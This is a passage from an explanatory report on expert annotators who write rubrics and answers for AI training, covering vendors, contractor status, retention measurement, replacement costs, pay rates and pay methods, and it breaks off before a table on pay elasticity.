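# Why expert annotators stay in AI training work or leave it: pay, transparency, variety, referrals and bonuses

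## What expert annotators do and how they are hired

Expert annotators are people with professional or advanced academic training who write, rate or check the data that companies use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include lawyers, doctors, scientists, programmers, bankers and screenwriters. Most work as freelancers for vendors, companies that recruit and pay them and sell their output to AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The work is divided into projects, each of which is one client's order for data, with its own instructions, pay rate and end date. Experts can usually stop whenever they like, so a vendor that wants the same people on its next project has to give them a reason to return.

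Human-data work, as the industry calls it, mostly produces example answers, preference ratings and rubrics. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes how each is used in training. An example answer is a complete response that an expert writes to a question, and the model learns to imitate it. For a preference rating, an expert ranks several of a model's responses to the same question. A second model learns to predict such rankings, and the first model then learns to produce responses that the second scores highly. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. Software can use it to score any number of new answers, and the model learns from the scores.

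### One legal task from start to finish

Suppose a corporate lawyer takes on a project for Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco. The legal matter below is invented, but the procedure is the one *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes for a test that Mercor built with 256 experts. The test measures how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with ordinary office software, can do the job of a lawyer, banker or consultant.

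A team of lawyers first spends five to ten days acting out a transaction. One plays the client, and others play the partner and associate. Together they write the emails, contracts and memos that a real transaction would produce, an average of 161 files. In one example, a buyer has agreed to purchase a company, and the company's largest customer leaves before the purchase is complete.

The lawyer then writes a question that can be answered from the files, in this case whether the buyer may withdraw. She tries it on several leading models. If they get it right, she makes it harder, for instance by having the answer depend on an exception in the contract's definitions.

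Next comes the rubric. Each criterion is a short statement that a grader can mark true or false:

- the answer states that the buyer may not withdraw;
- it identifies the exception for customers who leave because of the sale;
- it names the definition that contains the exception;
- it gives the last date for completing the purchase.

Vidgen and colleagues kept only criteria that an answer must meet to count as finished, and their legal tasks averaged between four and five criteria each. The lawyer also writes a model answer, or "gold output", and grades it against her own rubric to check that the two agree.

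Expert reviewers check the question, the rubric and the model answer over several rounds. For a fifth of the tasks in this test, another expert who had not helped write or review them did the work from scratch, which exposed a minor fault in one task out of ten.

A model then attempts the task. A separate model, the judge, receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. The judge's decisions matched those of human experts in 98.5 per cent of 747 cases. An answer that meets three of the lawyer's four criteria fails the test, because Vidgen and colleagues pass only answers that meet them all. A laboratory that uses the same task for training can score that answer at 0.75 and adjust the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Vidgen and colleagues point out that partial credit can be more informative for training than a pass or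 fail.

Other projects arrange the steps differently. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test by the vendor Scale AI, lawyers wrote a question and a rubric but no model answer. The rubrics were longer, with a median of 17 criteria for a legal question, and each criterion carried a weight between −10 and +10. An answer might earn 10 points for the right conclusion and 5 for a useful warning, then lose 6 for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. For *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Mercor test, experts could begin a rubric only after a reviewer had approved the question. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal questions, three different lawyers annotated in successive rounds, at $44.10 to $73.50 per lawyer for each question. Former attorneys at large law firms developed the rubrics for *JudgmentBench*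 (2026), and other legal experts reviewed them.

These are all tests that companies or researchers chose to publish. Laboratories keep most training data private, so the best evidence about commercial projects is what workers tell journalists. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. In commercial projects, the lawyer's job is often split among several people. Some write rubrics, some grade other people's rubrics, and some write ideal answers to rubrics that someone else wrote. Others write out each step of their reasoning, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model can later reason the same way. Still others write only "stumpers", requests on which current models fail.

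Tasks vary more outside the written professions. An aspiring screenwriter recorded himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while he rattled pots in his kitchen. A former online tutor listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each speaker started and stopped. For writers, the work can be close to their previous work. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* likens it to editing, because the trainer judges whether a text is clear and accurate.

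### Why laboratories turned to specialists

The first widely used chatbots owed much of their fluency to thousands of people who wrote sample replies and graded the models' attempts. By early 2025, people in the industry feared that this method was reaching its limit, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, an English excerpt from the same investigation. The method had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. In the legal example, a grader without legal training can tell which of two memos reads better, but probably not which one misstates the contract.

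A computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can improve at programming by trial and error without a human grader. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. To create one, laboratories have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field contains.

The work also gets harder as models improve, because a question that one model failed to answer last year may be trivial for its successor. Finding the next weakness takes knowledge of the field and some ingenuity. In 科技迷M's version of the investigation, a retail specialist who was trying to make models fail by asking them for stock-management dashboards said the task sounds easy but is very hard. Sarah Gumpinger, whose firm builds AI feedback for professional courses, told Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, that her team had expected more of the AI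 at first and soon had to invest heavily in fairly senior specialists.

### Laboratories, vendors and experts

A laboratory decides what its model should do better and orders data from a vendor. The vendor finds and supervises the experts, checks and delivers their work, and charges the laboratory more than it pays the experts. Contrary Research puts Mercor's mark-up at about 35 per cent in February 2024, so the client would have paid about $135 for an hour of work for which the expert received $100.

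The most recent figures come from Mercor, which was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million of new investment at a valuation of $20 billion in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, and wrote of "more than five million experts in our network". If the contractor and network figures are both right, well under one per cent of the network is working at any one time.

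The payments also suggest that most of these people work part-time. Four million dollars a day, seven days a week, comes to about $930 per contractor per week. That is roughly eleven hours of work at the average rate of $85 an hour that Contrary Research reports for October 2025, though the average could include a few people who work very long weeks and many who do almost nothing.

The other large vendors publish less, and several of the figures below are older.

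| Vendor | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surge AI (owner of DataAnnotation) | about one million annotators; revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Scale AI (owner of Outlier) | more than 700,000 people with degrees, as claimed in early 2026; revenue of about $870 million in 2024 | beSpacific; Contrary Research |
| Turing | more than three million software developers; annual revenue of about $300 million in early 2025 | Contrary Research |
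| micro1 | annual revenue rate above $100 million in December 2025, up from $7 million at the start of that year | Contrary Research |
| Handshake | 18 million students and alumni on its job site; entered human-data work in 2025 | Contrary Research |

The headcounts here are, like Mercor's five million, closer to membership lists than to workforces. An expert can also appear on several of them.

### From advertisement to payment

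A former content marketer who goes by the name Katya told the reporter for The Verge and New York Magazine how she came to the work, according to 科技迷M's version of the story. She saw a LinkedIn post in which a company called Crossing Hurdles offered copywriting from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where a page told her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI called Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the tab. Some weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation from Mercor and did the interview. Melvin, a male voice without a face, asked specific questions about her CV.

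Such interviews last about 20 minutes, according to Contrary Research. Candidates may retake them up to three times, and a result counts for later projects that need the same skills. Demanding projects have further screening steps. Bencheck and colleagues interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid those who did well to take a one- to two-hour test in writing questions and rubrics. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, OpenAI required a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

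Katya's offer arrived by email a few weeks after the interview. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install software that tracks working time and computer activity. Mercor also requires proof of identity, an agreement on confidentiality and ownership of the work, a tax form, and an account with a payment service, according to Contrary Research. Experts cannot log any hours until they have completed all of this paperwork.

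Mercor then added her to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where several hundred people were already writing questions, model answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to reviewers elsewhere. Supervisors post instructions and news in such channels, and on some projects they remove people whose work isn't good enough. Annotators on these projects are paid for the hours that the software records. Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good, but the client cancelled the project within days. She received her next offer on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was scheduled for 45 minutes after the deadline to sign.

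### What it means to be a contractor

Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing present themselves as something like Uber for people who train AI. Like Uber drivers, these experts usually work as independent contractors, so the law treats each of them as a small business selling a service. They can choose their hours, turn down projects, keep another job and, unless their contract forbids it, work for a rival vendor at the same time.

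She also falls outside most of the law that protects employees. In the United States a contractor has no right to a minimum wage for hours spent on training or waiting, no right to a higher rate for overtime, and normally no unemployment insurance. The vendor owes her no health insurance, paid leave or pension contributions. She pays both halves of the social security and Medicare taxes, about 15 per cent of her earnings, whereas an employee pays 7.65 per cent and the employer matches it. Like contractors, individual employees can be dismissed without notice by most American employers. But a large employer must generally give 60 days' warning of a mass lay-off, and a vendor that closes a project with several hundred contractors has no such duty.

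Vendors have reason to prefer contractors because orders come in bursts. A laboratory may want several hundred lawyers for three weeks and none in the fourth. A vendor would have to keep paying employees between orders or lay them off each time, but it pays contractors only for the duration of a project. Mercor has about 400 employees of its own.

American courts and agencies decide whether someone is a contractor or an employee by looking at the actual working relationship, above all at how far the company controls the way people work, rather than at the label in the contract. A proposed class action of May 2025 accuses Surge AI of misclassification, which means treating people as contractors when they are legally employees. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, covers American data workers in general rather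 than experts. It lists flexible, accessible work among the things they value, and unpaid training, missing benefits and sudden loss of access to work among their complaints.

### Who the experts are

Nobody has counted expert annotators separately. The nearest figures come from Deel, which handles international hiring and payroll. Cunningham reports that by the end of 2025, more than 70,000 people were working as AI trainers for over 600 organisations. Of these, 58 per cent lived in the United States, 7.2 per cent in India, 4.6 per cent in the Philippines, 2.1 per cent in Canada and 1.7 per cent in Kenya. The total includes both physicians and people who do basic labelling, and it probably reflects Deel's customers more than the whole industry. Contrary Research names India as the largest source of Mercor's talent, ahead of the United States, so the American majority may not hold for every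 vendor. The gender balance also varies by field, with women in the United States holding 55 per cent of the AI-trainer roles for psychologists and 26 per cent of those for mathematicians.

The experts who contributed to the published tests are senior. Vidgen and colleagues' contributors had an average of 12.9 years of professional experience, and GDPval's had 14. Both groups were strictly selected, with OpenAI requiring at least four years in the occupation for GDPval, so they are a poor guide to the typical expert. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a more mixed workforce: professionals who have lost their jobs, writers without enough work, full-time employees earning a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find a first job.

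Many take up annotation because other work has become scarce. In August 2025 Handshake had over 16 per cent fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each posting drew 26 per cent more applications. Chris, a television writer interviewed by The Verge and New York Magazine, lost a regular commission, and training AI is now his only income. 科技迷M relays that he later learned the production company was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Futurism mentions Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist who took up this kind of work after losing his job in 2024.

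Others have reasons besides money. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that many workers see training AI as perhaps the only way to stay relevant as automation spreads. Katya found working with the models interesting and said her first project felt like having a real job. Interviews like these show that each motive exists but not how common it is. The proportions matter for retention because someone filling a gap between jobs will probably leave when she finds a permanent job, however well the vendor treats her.

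## What it costs when an expert leaves, and how retention is measured

A lawyer may stop annotating because she has taken a permanent job and turned down her next project, a colleague because the client has cancelled the project, and another because the vendor has closed her account. A vendor that only counts who is still working would record all three the same way, although only the first chose to leave.

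Retention is the share of experts who are still working, or who accept further work, after a stated time. A quit is a departure that the expert chooses. Project endings and removals by the vendor also lower retention, but higher pay would not have prevented them. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a data worker called R who learned by email that the company had deactivated his account. The company would give no details of the violation. The essay also explains that this kind of work tends to run out because a developer has less need to buy examples of a skill once its model has learned it.

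### Separating quits from other departures

Suppose 100 lawyers start on a project, and 10 quit in the first week. At the end of that week, the client cuts its order, which leaves 35 without work, and the vendor removes 5 whose rubrics failed review. Of the 50 who remain, 5 quit in the second week, leaving 45 of the original 100. That figure alone doesn't show that the pay was too low, because 40 of the 55 departures would have happened at any rate of pay.

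Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts people only for as long as they could have quit. In each of the two weeks, 90 per cent of the lawyers who had work stayed, so estimated retention over both weeks is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. *Shared Hardships Strengthen Bonds* (2024) applies the same method to truck drivers. The method assumes that people who drop out of the count would otherwise have quit at the same rate as those who remained in it.

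The assumption can fail, because a shortage of work or the threat of removal also leads people to quit. *Dropout Prediction in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Bhattacharyya, 2016) reports that workers on crowdsourcing sites who repeatedly fail to win jobs lose interest and may eventually drop out. A vendor with little work to offer can therefore expect more quits as well as more project endings. Strict standards also lead people to quit. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that randomly varied the accuracy required of 1,134 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short online tasks. Workers who fell below a high threshold often chose to stop.

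Freelancers also rarely say they are leaving. They stop answering, and the vendor has to decide how many ignored offers count as quitting. If Katya, the former content marketer, had missed the deadline on her Sunday-evening offer, a vendor could easily have recorded it as a refusal.

### Choosing the starting group and the period

A retention figure also depends on who is in the starting group. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that online labour platforms had 163 million registered freelancer profiles. About 19 million freelancers had found work through a platform, and 5 million had completed at least ten projects or earned at least $1,000. If those 5 million count as retained, the retention rate is 3 per cent of everyone who registered or 26 per cent of everyone who found work.

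Mercor's figures pose a similar problem. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Mercor has hired more than 100,000 contractors and that more than 30,000 are active each week. The ratio of about 30 per cent is not a retention rate, because the 100,000 include people whose projects have ended and people who joined last week. A burst of hiring would raise the ratio even if nobody stayed any longer.

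A retention rate is also hard to interpret without the period it covers. HireArt, which employs contract workers on behalf of its clients, took over 88 workers at the driverless-car company Zoox. The summary of *Zoox achieves 90% contractor retention and a 45-point NPS lift with HireArt* gives no period for the 90 per cent. If it were a monthly rate, only 28 per cent of the workers would remain after a year.

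### Why surveys of current workers overstate satisfaction

A survey of current workers misses everyone who was unhappy enough to leave. Suppose that 60 of 100 new experts like the work and 40 dislike it. Each month, 10 per cent of those who like it and 40 per cent of those who dislike it quit. After three months, about 44 who like the work and 9 who dislike it remain. A survey would then show about five in six satisfied, although nobody had changed their mind. Any satisfaction index that a vendor builds from current workers' answers has the same problem.

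Long-serving workers can differ from the rest in other ways. Those who had completed at least 100 of Hata and colleagues' tasks were older than the workforce as a whole and more likely to be women. Researchers have to follow people over time to see how their opinions change. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025) does this with online freelancers, who increasingly gave up the idea that platform work could be a long-term career. Interviews by journalists may overstate dissatisfaction, since people with a grievance have more reason to talk.

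People may also stay in work they dislike because they have no better option. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) draws on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, most of whom did general labelling. Poor pay drives many workers away, so some companies have recruited disabled people through local government schemes. Yang writes that these recruits are less likely to quit because the job is often their last resort.

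*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (Ahmadzadeh, Adhyapak and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that project managers advertise to people with disabilities, partly to spread opportunities more fairly and partly because people with few other sources of extra income are likely to be more committed. A project that followed this advice might have excellent retention, but that would be little evidence of how well it treated its annotators.

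### What it takes to replace an expert

Replacement cost is what a vendor spends, and loses in output and quality, to bring a new expert to the level of the one who left. No vendor seems to have published a monetary figure for it, though several companies have described it. Careerflow's *How to Build a High-Quality Human Annotation Workforce* warns that a company must find, vet and train someone again, and that the newcomer then needs weeks or months to catch up. HireArt's *The AI Trainer Playbook* says that losing experienced annotators can make data less consistent and delay model training. Both texts are marketing, and HireArt uses its warning to argue for hiring annotators as employees, a service it sells.

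Recruiting is cheap for a vendor that already has suitable people waiting. Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for research and AI training, has about 200,000 active participants and a waiting list of more than a million. In an interview with Asplund, *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White says the company rarely recruits elsewhere, except for small numbers of people with very specific skills. She still wants participants to be "sticky" and says many have stayed for years.

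Joe Kim runs Office Hours, a marketplace where clients pay to consult experts. He told Asplund in *Joe Kim, CEO of Office Hours, on the end of crowdwork* that traditional firms in this business keep few of their best experts and spend a lot of time finding new ones. After one or two bad calls, he said, many experts conclude, "There's no amount of money where I would do that again." Kim competes with these firms, and advising an investor by phone is different work from annotation. But if he is right about why those experts left, higher pay would not have kept them.

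**Vetting** takes time because a vendor has to assess more people than it hires. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, according to Contrary Research. If each had done one 20-minute AI interview, that would have taken 156,000 hours of the applicants' time, but far less of Mercor's. Human assessment is more expensive. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI models on professional tasks, gave candidates an exam in their field and then a trial task under the same instructions as the real work, and excluded those who did poorly.

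A short trial can be enough to judge a worker on simple tasks. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth, with an average error of 3.4 per cent. But many of those tasks took about four minutes, while five legal tasks like the ones in Katya's project, at several hours each, could fill most of a week.

Training a replacement takes both the trainer's time and the newcomer's. A vendor that does not pay for training hours passes part of the replacement cost to the newcomer, so it loses less when someone leaves. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues suggest giving applicants five to ten images to annotate before any full training. Many will give up then, before the project has spent much on them.

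The cost of **slower early work** is harder to estimate. Workers in Hata and colleagues' study became faster with practice but no more accurate. Their average accuracy on image descriptions was 97.9 per cent at the start and 96.6 per cent at the end. On harder material, practice may also improve quality. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues write from their own experience with scientific images that annotators become extremely good after a few rounds of feedback from scientists, and that some can soon review other people's work. They advise managers to keep such annotators even if it means paying them more than first agreed.

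**Extra review** is the only component for which projects publish times, and those times cover only routine checks. For *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025), annotators took an average of 55 minutes to label each item and 20 minutes to verify it. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical test with cases from 141 physicians, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of those that remained after screening. These checks applied to everyone's work, so they don't show how much extra review a newcomer needs. But if each of a new annotator's legal items needed a second 20-minute check, the time per item would rise from 75 to 95 minutes, or by 27 per cent.

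Equitable Growth (2020), an American research organisation, estimates that the total cost of replacing an ordinary employee who leaves for a better job averages 40 per cent of annual salary. At that rate, replacing an expert who works 60 hours a month at $85 an hour, or $61,200 a year, would cost about $24,500. This is probably far too high for annotation, where the expert might have stayed only a few months and the vendor may have a list of candidates who have already passed an interview.

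### When a raise pays for itself

Suppose a vendor wants to keep a team at a constant size. The monthly leaving rate, q, is the probability that an expert who is active at the start of a month has quit by its end. If replacing her costs C dollars, then

turnover cost per place per month = q × C.

A raise of r dollars an hour costs r × H for an expert who works H hours a month. If it lowers the leaving rate from q₀ to q₁, it pays for itself when

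r × H ≤ (q₀ − q₁) × C.

In an invented example, replacing an expert costs $3,000, each expert works 60 hours a month, and a raise lowers the share who leave each month from 25 to 15 per cent. The monthly cost of turnover falls from $750 to $450 per position, and the $300 saved covers a raise of $5 an hour. Even a large fall in quits pays for only a modest raise, because most of the raise goes to people who would have stayed that month anyway.

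The break-even raise shrinks quickly when one of the inputs changes:

| Change to the example | Monthly saving per place | Break-even raise per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $5.00 |
| Replacement costs $900 instead of $3,000 | $90 | $1.50 |
| Leaving rate falls only to 23 per cent | $60 | $1.00 |
| Experts work 150 hours a month instead of 60 | $300 | $2.00 |

With a replacement cost of $900, a raise of $5 an hour would cost $300 a month and save $90, so the vendor would spend less by letting people leave and replacing them. The same test works for a bonus, with its monthly cost in place of r × H.

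Higher pay can also raise productivity, which the formula leaves out. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, studied a large American company that introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Half of its warehouses already paid more than that, so the economists could compare them with the warehouses where pay rose. A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5 per cent, halved departures and increased boxes moved per hour by 5.7 per cent. Since output rose at least as much as pay, the raise would have paid for itself even if replacing workers had cost the company nothing. The raises came during the pandemic, but an earlier raise at a single warehouse had similar effects.

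Economists call a wage an efficiency wage when a firm pays more than it needs to fill its jobs and recovers the extra cost through lower turnover or better work. If higher pay makes experts more careful, a vendor can afford a larger raise than the formula gives.

The formula also assumes a constant leaving rate, but new workers often leave faster than experienced ones. Among the truck drivers in *Shared Hardships Strengthen Bonds*, departures in 2019 fell markedly after about the fifteenth week, although after 2020 even long-serving drivers left more often. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues warn that annotators may leave after only a few hours. If half of newcomers leave before they are fully trained, a vendor must recruit two on average to replace one experienced expert.

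The cost of losing an annotator also depends on who leaves. In the three Mechanical Turk projects that Hata and colleagues analysed, the most active fifth of workers did about 90 per cent of the work. For a vendor with a similar pattern, losing a few regulars could do more harm than losing dozens of occasional contributors.

Some turnover can be useful. Siebert, Zubanov and colleagues (2006), in *Labour Turnover and Labour Productivity in a Retail Organization*, followed 347 shops of a British clothing retailer and found that productivity peaked when about 20 per cent of staff quit each year and a similar number joined. That is less than 2 per cent a month, so the finding does not suggest that a vendor benefits from losing 15 or 25 per cent a month.

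All of this applies only while the vendor needs someone in the expert's role. If a project ends next week, the vendor will not train a successor, and a departure costs it little unless it wanted the same expert for its next project.

### What studies of other workers can tell us about experts

Few researchers have studied retention among expert annotators, so it helps to rank the evidence by how closely the people studied resemble them. The closest evidence comes from experts themselves, followed by evidence from low-paid online task workers, such as those on Mechanical Turk. These workers also produce data as freelancers, but they usually do short tasks that need no professional training. Ordinary employees resemble expert annotators least, because they have set jobs and an employer.

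Studies of people more similar to expert annotators do not always provide stronger evidence. Emanuel and Harrington had personnel records and a direct measure of output from dozens of warehouses, whereas much of what is known about experts comes from interviews and companies' own statements. A finding about employees can therefore be better established and still be a poor guide to what a lawyer doing annotation work will do.

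Experts can leave more easily than most employees because they may already have another job, or can sell the same hours to a rival vendor. They may also need a larger raise to persuade them to stay. The $1 raise in the warehouses was 5.5 per cent of pay, and the same percentage for an expert on $85 an hour would be about $4.70.

Yang reports that specialists in rich countries can earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour, though such tasks are rare, while most of the interviewees normally earned as little as 6 Australian dollars a day. People with no other income may put up with treatment that a practising doctor would not. Experts also differ in how much they depend on this work. The television writer Chris, for example, has no other income.

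The Mechanical Turk tasks were open only to workers with an approval rating of 95 per cent, so a few rejections could cost someone access to other work. That gives workers a reason to abandon a task before their rating suffers. A poor review on a vendor's platform probably does an expert less harm, because her degree and professional record remain valuable elsewhere.

An expert who quits in the middle of a task costs a vendor more than an image labeler who quits. If a lawyer stops halfway through a rubric, someone else has to read the same contracts and emails before continuing, whereas an image labeler can stop between two images and leave nothing unfinished. An expert who is thinking of leaving may wait until the task is done.

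## How much experts are paid and how pay affects staying

### Advertised rates in late 2026

In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which takes the figures from Bloomberg. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that Mercor and similar vendors were recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more.

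Many listings offer much less. A job board reads the vendors' public listings every hour and publishes the median rate that each vendor advertises in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. These were the vendors with the highest and lowest medians in four fields:

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Vendors compared |
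|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

An attorney on $400 an hour would earn almost three times the median at the vendor that advertises the most for legal work.

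Some of these gaps may exist because the vendors recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance combined, while Volga Partners advertised $24. For maths and science, the median across all vendors was $90, with AfterQuery at $114, Alignerr at $100, micro1 at $90, Handshake AI at $75 and Invisible at $37. Vendors probably also differ in the seniority they ask for. A $300 listing might be for a surgeon and a $24 listing for a bookkeeper, so the figures don't show how much one person would gain by changing vendor.

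### Why earnings differ from advertised rates

An advertised rate is often the maximum or minimum of a range, such as the attorney's "up to $400" or the "from $45" in the advertisement Katya answered.

The medians also count every listing equally, although an expert's chance of getting a job depends on how many places each listing has. A listing with three places at $300 would count as much as one with 3,000 places at $21. Specialist roles that are hard to fill probably stay open longer, so they are more likely to appear on any given day. The medians also leave out roles with no stated rate.

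A high hourly rate adds little to someone's income if they get few hours of work. In autumn 2025, Mercor was paying its 30,000 contractors a total of about $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. At the average rate of $95 an hour that Foody had quoted, that comes to less than four hours of work a week per contractor. Someone working 20 hours a week at $21 an hour would have earned more than the average Mercor contractor.

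The effective hourly rate takes account of unpaid time. It is an expert's total earnings divided by all the hours she spends, including unpaid training, waiting and disputes:

effective hourly rate = advertised rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours).

A chemist on a project that pays $90 an hour might work 20 paid hours and spend another 8 unpaid hours on training, waiting for tasks and disputing a rejected one. She would earn $1,800 for 28 hours, or about $64 an hour. A project that advertised $70 an hour and paid for all 28 hours would have paid her more.

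The effective rate depends heavily on how long the project lasts, because much of the unpaid time comes at the start. If all eight unpaid hours were for training, the chemist's effective rate would be $50 after 10 paid hours and $83 after 100. Short projects can therefore pay badly even when the advertised rate is good. They also make it hard for workers to plan. 科技迷M relays that Katya had been saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat when the client cancelled her first project.

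Experts know the advertised rate before they start, but they learn how much they actually earn per hour only by doing the work. Some may leave early because they earn less than they expected. A vendor could reduce this disappointment by paying for training, without changing the advertised rate.

### Payment by the task and by the hour

If a vendor expects each rubric to take about two hours, it could pay $180 per rubric or $90 per hour, and an expert who works at that speed would earn the same either way.

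If the vendor pays $180 per task, an expert who finishes in an hour and a half earns $120 an hour. This gives her a reason to work efficiently, but also to skim the instructions and leave difficult tasks to others. Mercor warns clients about both problems in a guide to paying annotators. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry but gives the expert a reason to work slowly. Mercor suggests choosing people who find the work meaningful, recording their hours with software and looking into anyone who takes unusually long.

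Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at the start of a project. It has a financial interest in this recommendation because it charges clients a fixed percentage of what the experts earn, so its income rises with their hours and rates. Mercor acknowledges in its guide that vendors have an incentive to recommend overqualified people.

Fixed fees and hourly pay differ most when the client changes the instructions, which Mercor considers almost certain to happen within a month. Suppose the client now wants every criterion to cite a page in the case files, and the rubric takes three hours instead of two. An expert paid a fixed $180 per rubric then earns $60 an hour instead of $90 until the vendor sets a new fee. An expert paid by the hour still earns $90 an hour, and the client's cost per rubric rises from $180 to $270 before the vendor's mark-up.

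A vendor can also pay by the hour but limit the paid time for each task. With a two-hour cap, the same expert would earn:

| Time the rubric takes | $180 per rubric | $90 an hour | $90 an hour, capped at two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $180 ($120 an hour) | $135 ($90 an hour) | $135 ($90 an hour) |
| 2 hours | $180 ($90 an hour) | $180 ($90 an hour) | $180 ($90 an hour) |
| 3 hours | $180 ($60 an hour) | $270 ($90 an hour) | $180 ($60 an hour) |

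Under a cap, an expert's effective hourly pay falls when a task runs past the limit but doesn't rise when a task is quick. Mercor lists caps as an option for clients but notes that they discourage people from taking on complex tasks. In a lawsuit, a former Scale AI worker alleges that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then reduced or refused pay for work past a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025).

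No study seems to have compared how long experts stay under each pay method. Newcomers probably earn the least per hour under per-task pay, since people become faster with practice, as Hata and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. If a newcomer needs three hours for a rubric and an experienced colleague needs half that, a $180 fee works out to $60 an hour for the newcomer and $120 for the colleague. A vendor might then lose newcomers soon after recruiting and vetting them, while its fastest experts would have a good reason to stay.

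### Does higher pay keep people working?

The most direct experiments on how pay affects staying involve low-paid online task workers. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), Dube, Jacobs and colleagues measured the labour supply elasticity of Mechanical Turk workers, which is the percentage change in the work they offer when pay changes by 1 per cent. A 10 per cent raise brings about 10 per cent more work if the elasticity is 1, and about 1 per cent more if it is 0.1.

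They reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In two of these, workers completed a short task and then received an offer to do more of it. One experiment offered 328 people between 10 and 25 cents to transcribe text, and the other offered more than 5,000 people between 5 and 15 cents to tag pages of the 1850 US census. Offering 10% more pay raised the share of workers who continued by about 0.5% to 2.4% (an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.24), depending on the experiment and the group of workers.

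The other three experiments tested whether pay attracts people to a task. Researchers posted a cheap survey that asked respondents if they wanted to hear about future work. Those who said yes later saw a new task at a randomly chosen rate, and could not see what others were offered. In one case, researchers offered three groups of 600 people 3, 4 and 5 cents respectively for judging whether a product review was positive. The numbers who accepted were 357, 351 and 371, so raising pay by two-thirds brought in only 14 more people.

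In another experiment, the task was to think of uses for a brick. Of those offered nothing, 52 per cent did the task, compared with 69 per cent of those offered 25 cents. The three experiments together gave an elasticity of 0.06.

Dube and colleagues also collected records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and checked whether better-paid batches filled faster. Buyers may pay more for long or dull tasks, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore used machine learning to predict each batch's pay and filling time from its task description and other details, then tested whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.08, close to the experimental result.

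These studies carefully measured whether workers would spend a few more minutes on a task, often in the same sitting and for a few cents. Experts instead decide whether to accept another project, perhaps weeks later. For an expert who works 60 hours a month, a raise of $8 an hour adds $480 to monthly pay.

Ordinary employees seem to respond far more to pay than Mechanical Turk workers do. In the warehouses that Emanuel and Harrington studied, a 5.5 per cent raise halved departures. To compare this with the Mechanical Turk figures, we need the share of workers who stay. If monthly departures fell from 10 to 5 per cent, that share would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, which is an increase of about 5.6 per cent and an elasticity of about 1.

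The vendor in the earlier invented example loses 25 per cent of its experts each month and spends $3,000 to replace each one. If they work 60 hours a month at $85 an hour, a 10 per cent raise costs $510 per expert per month. What it saves depends on the elasticity of staying:

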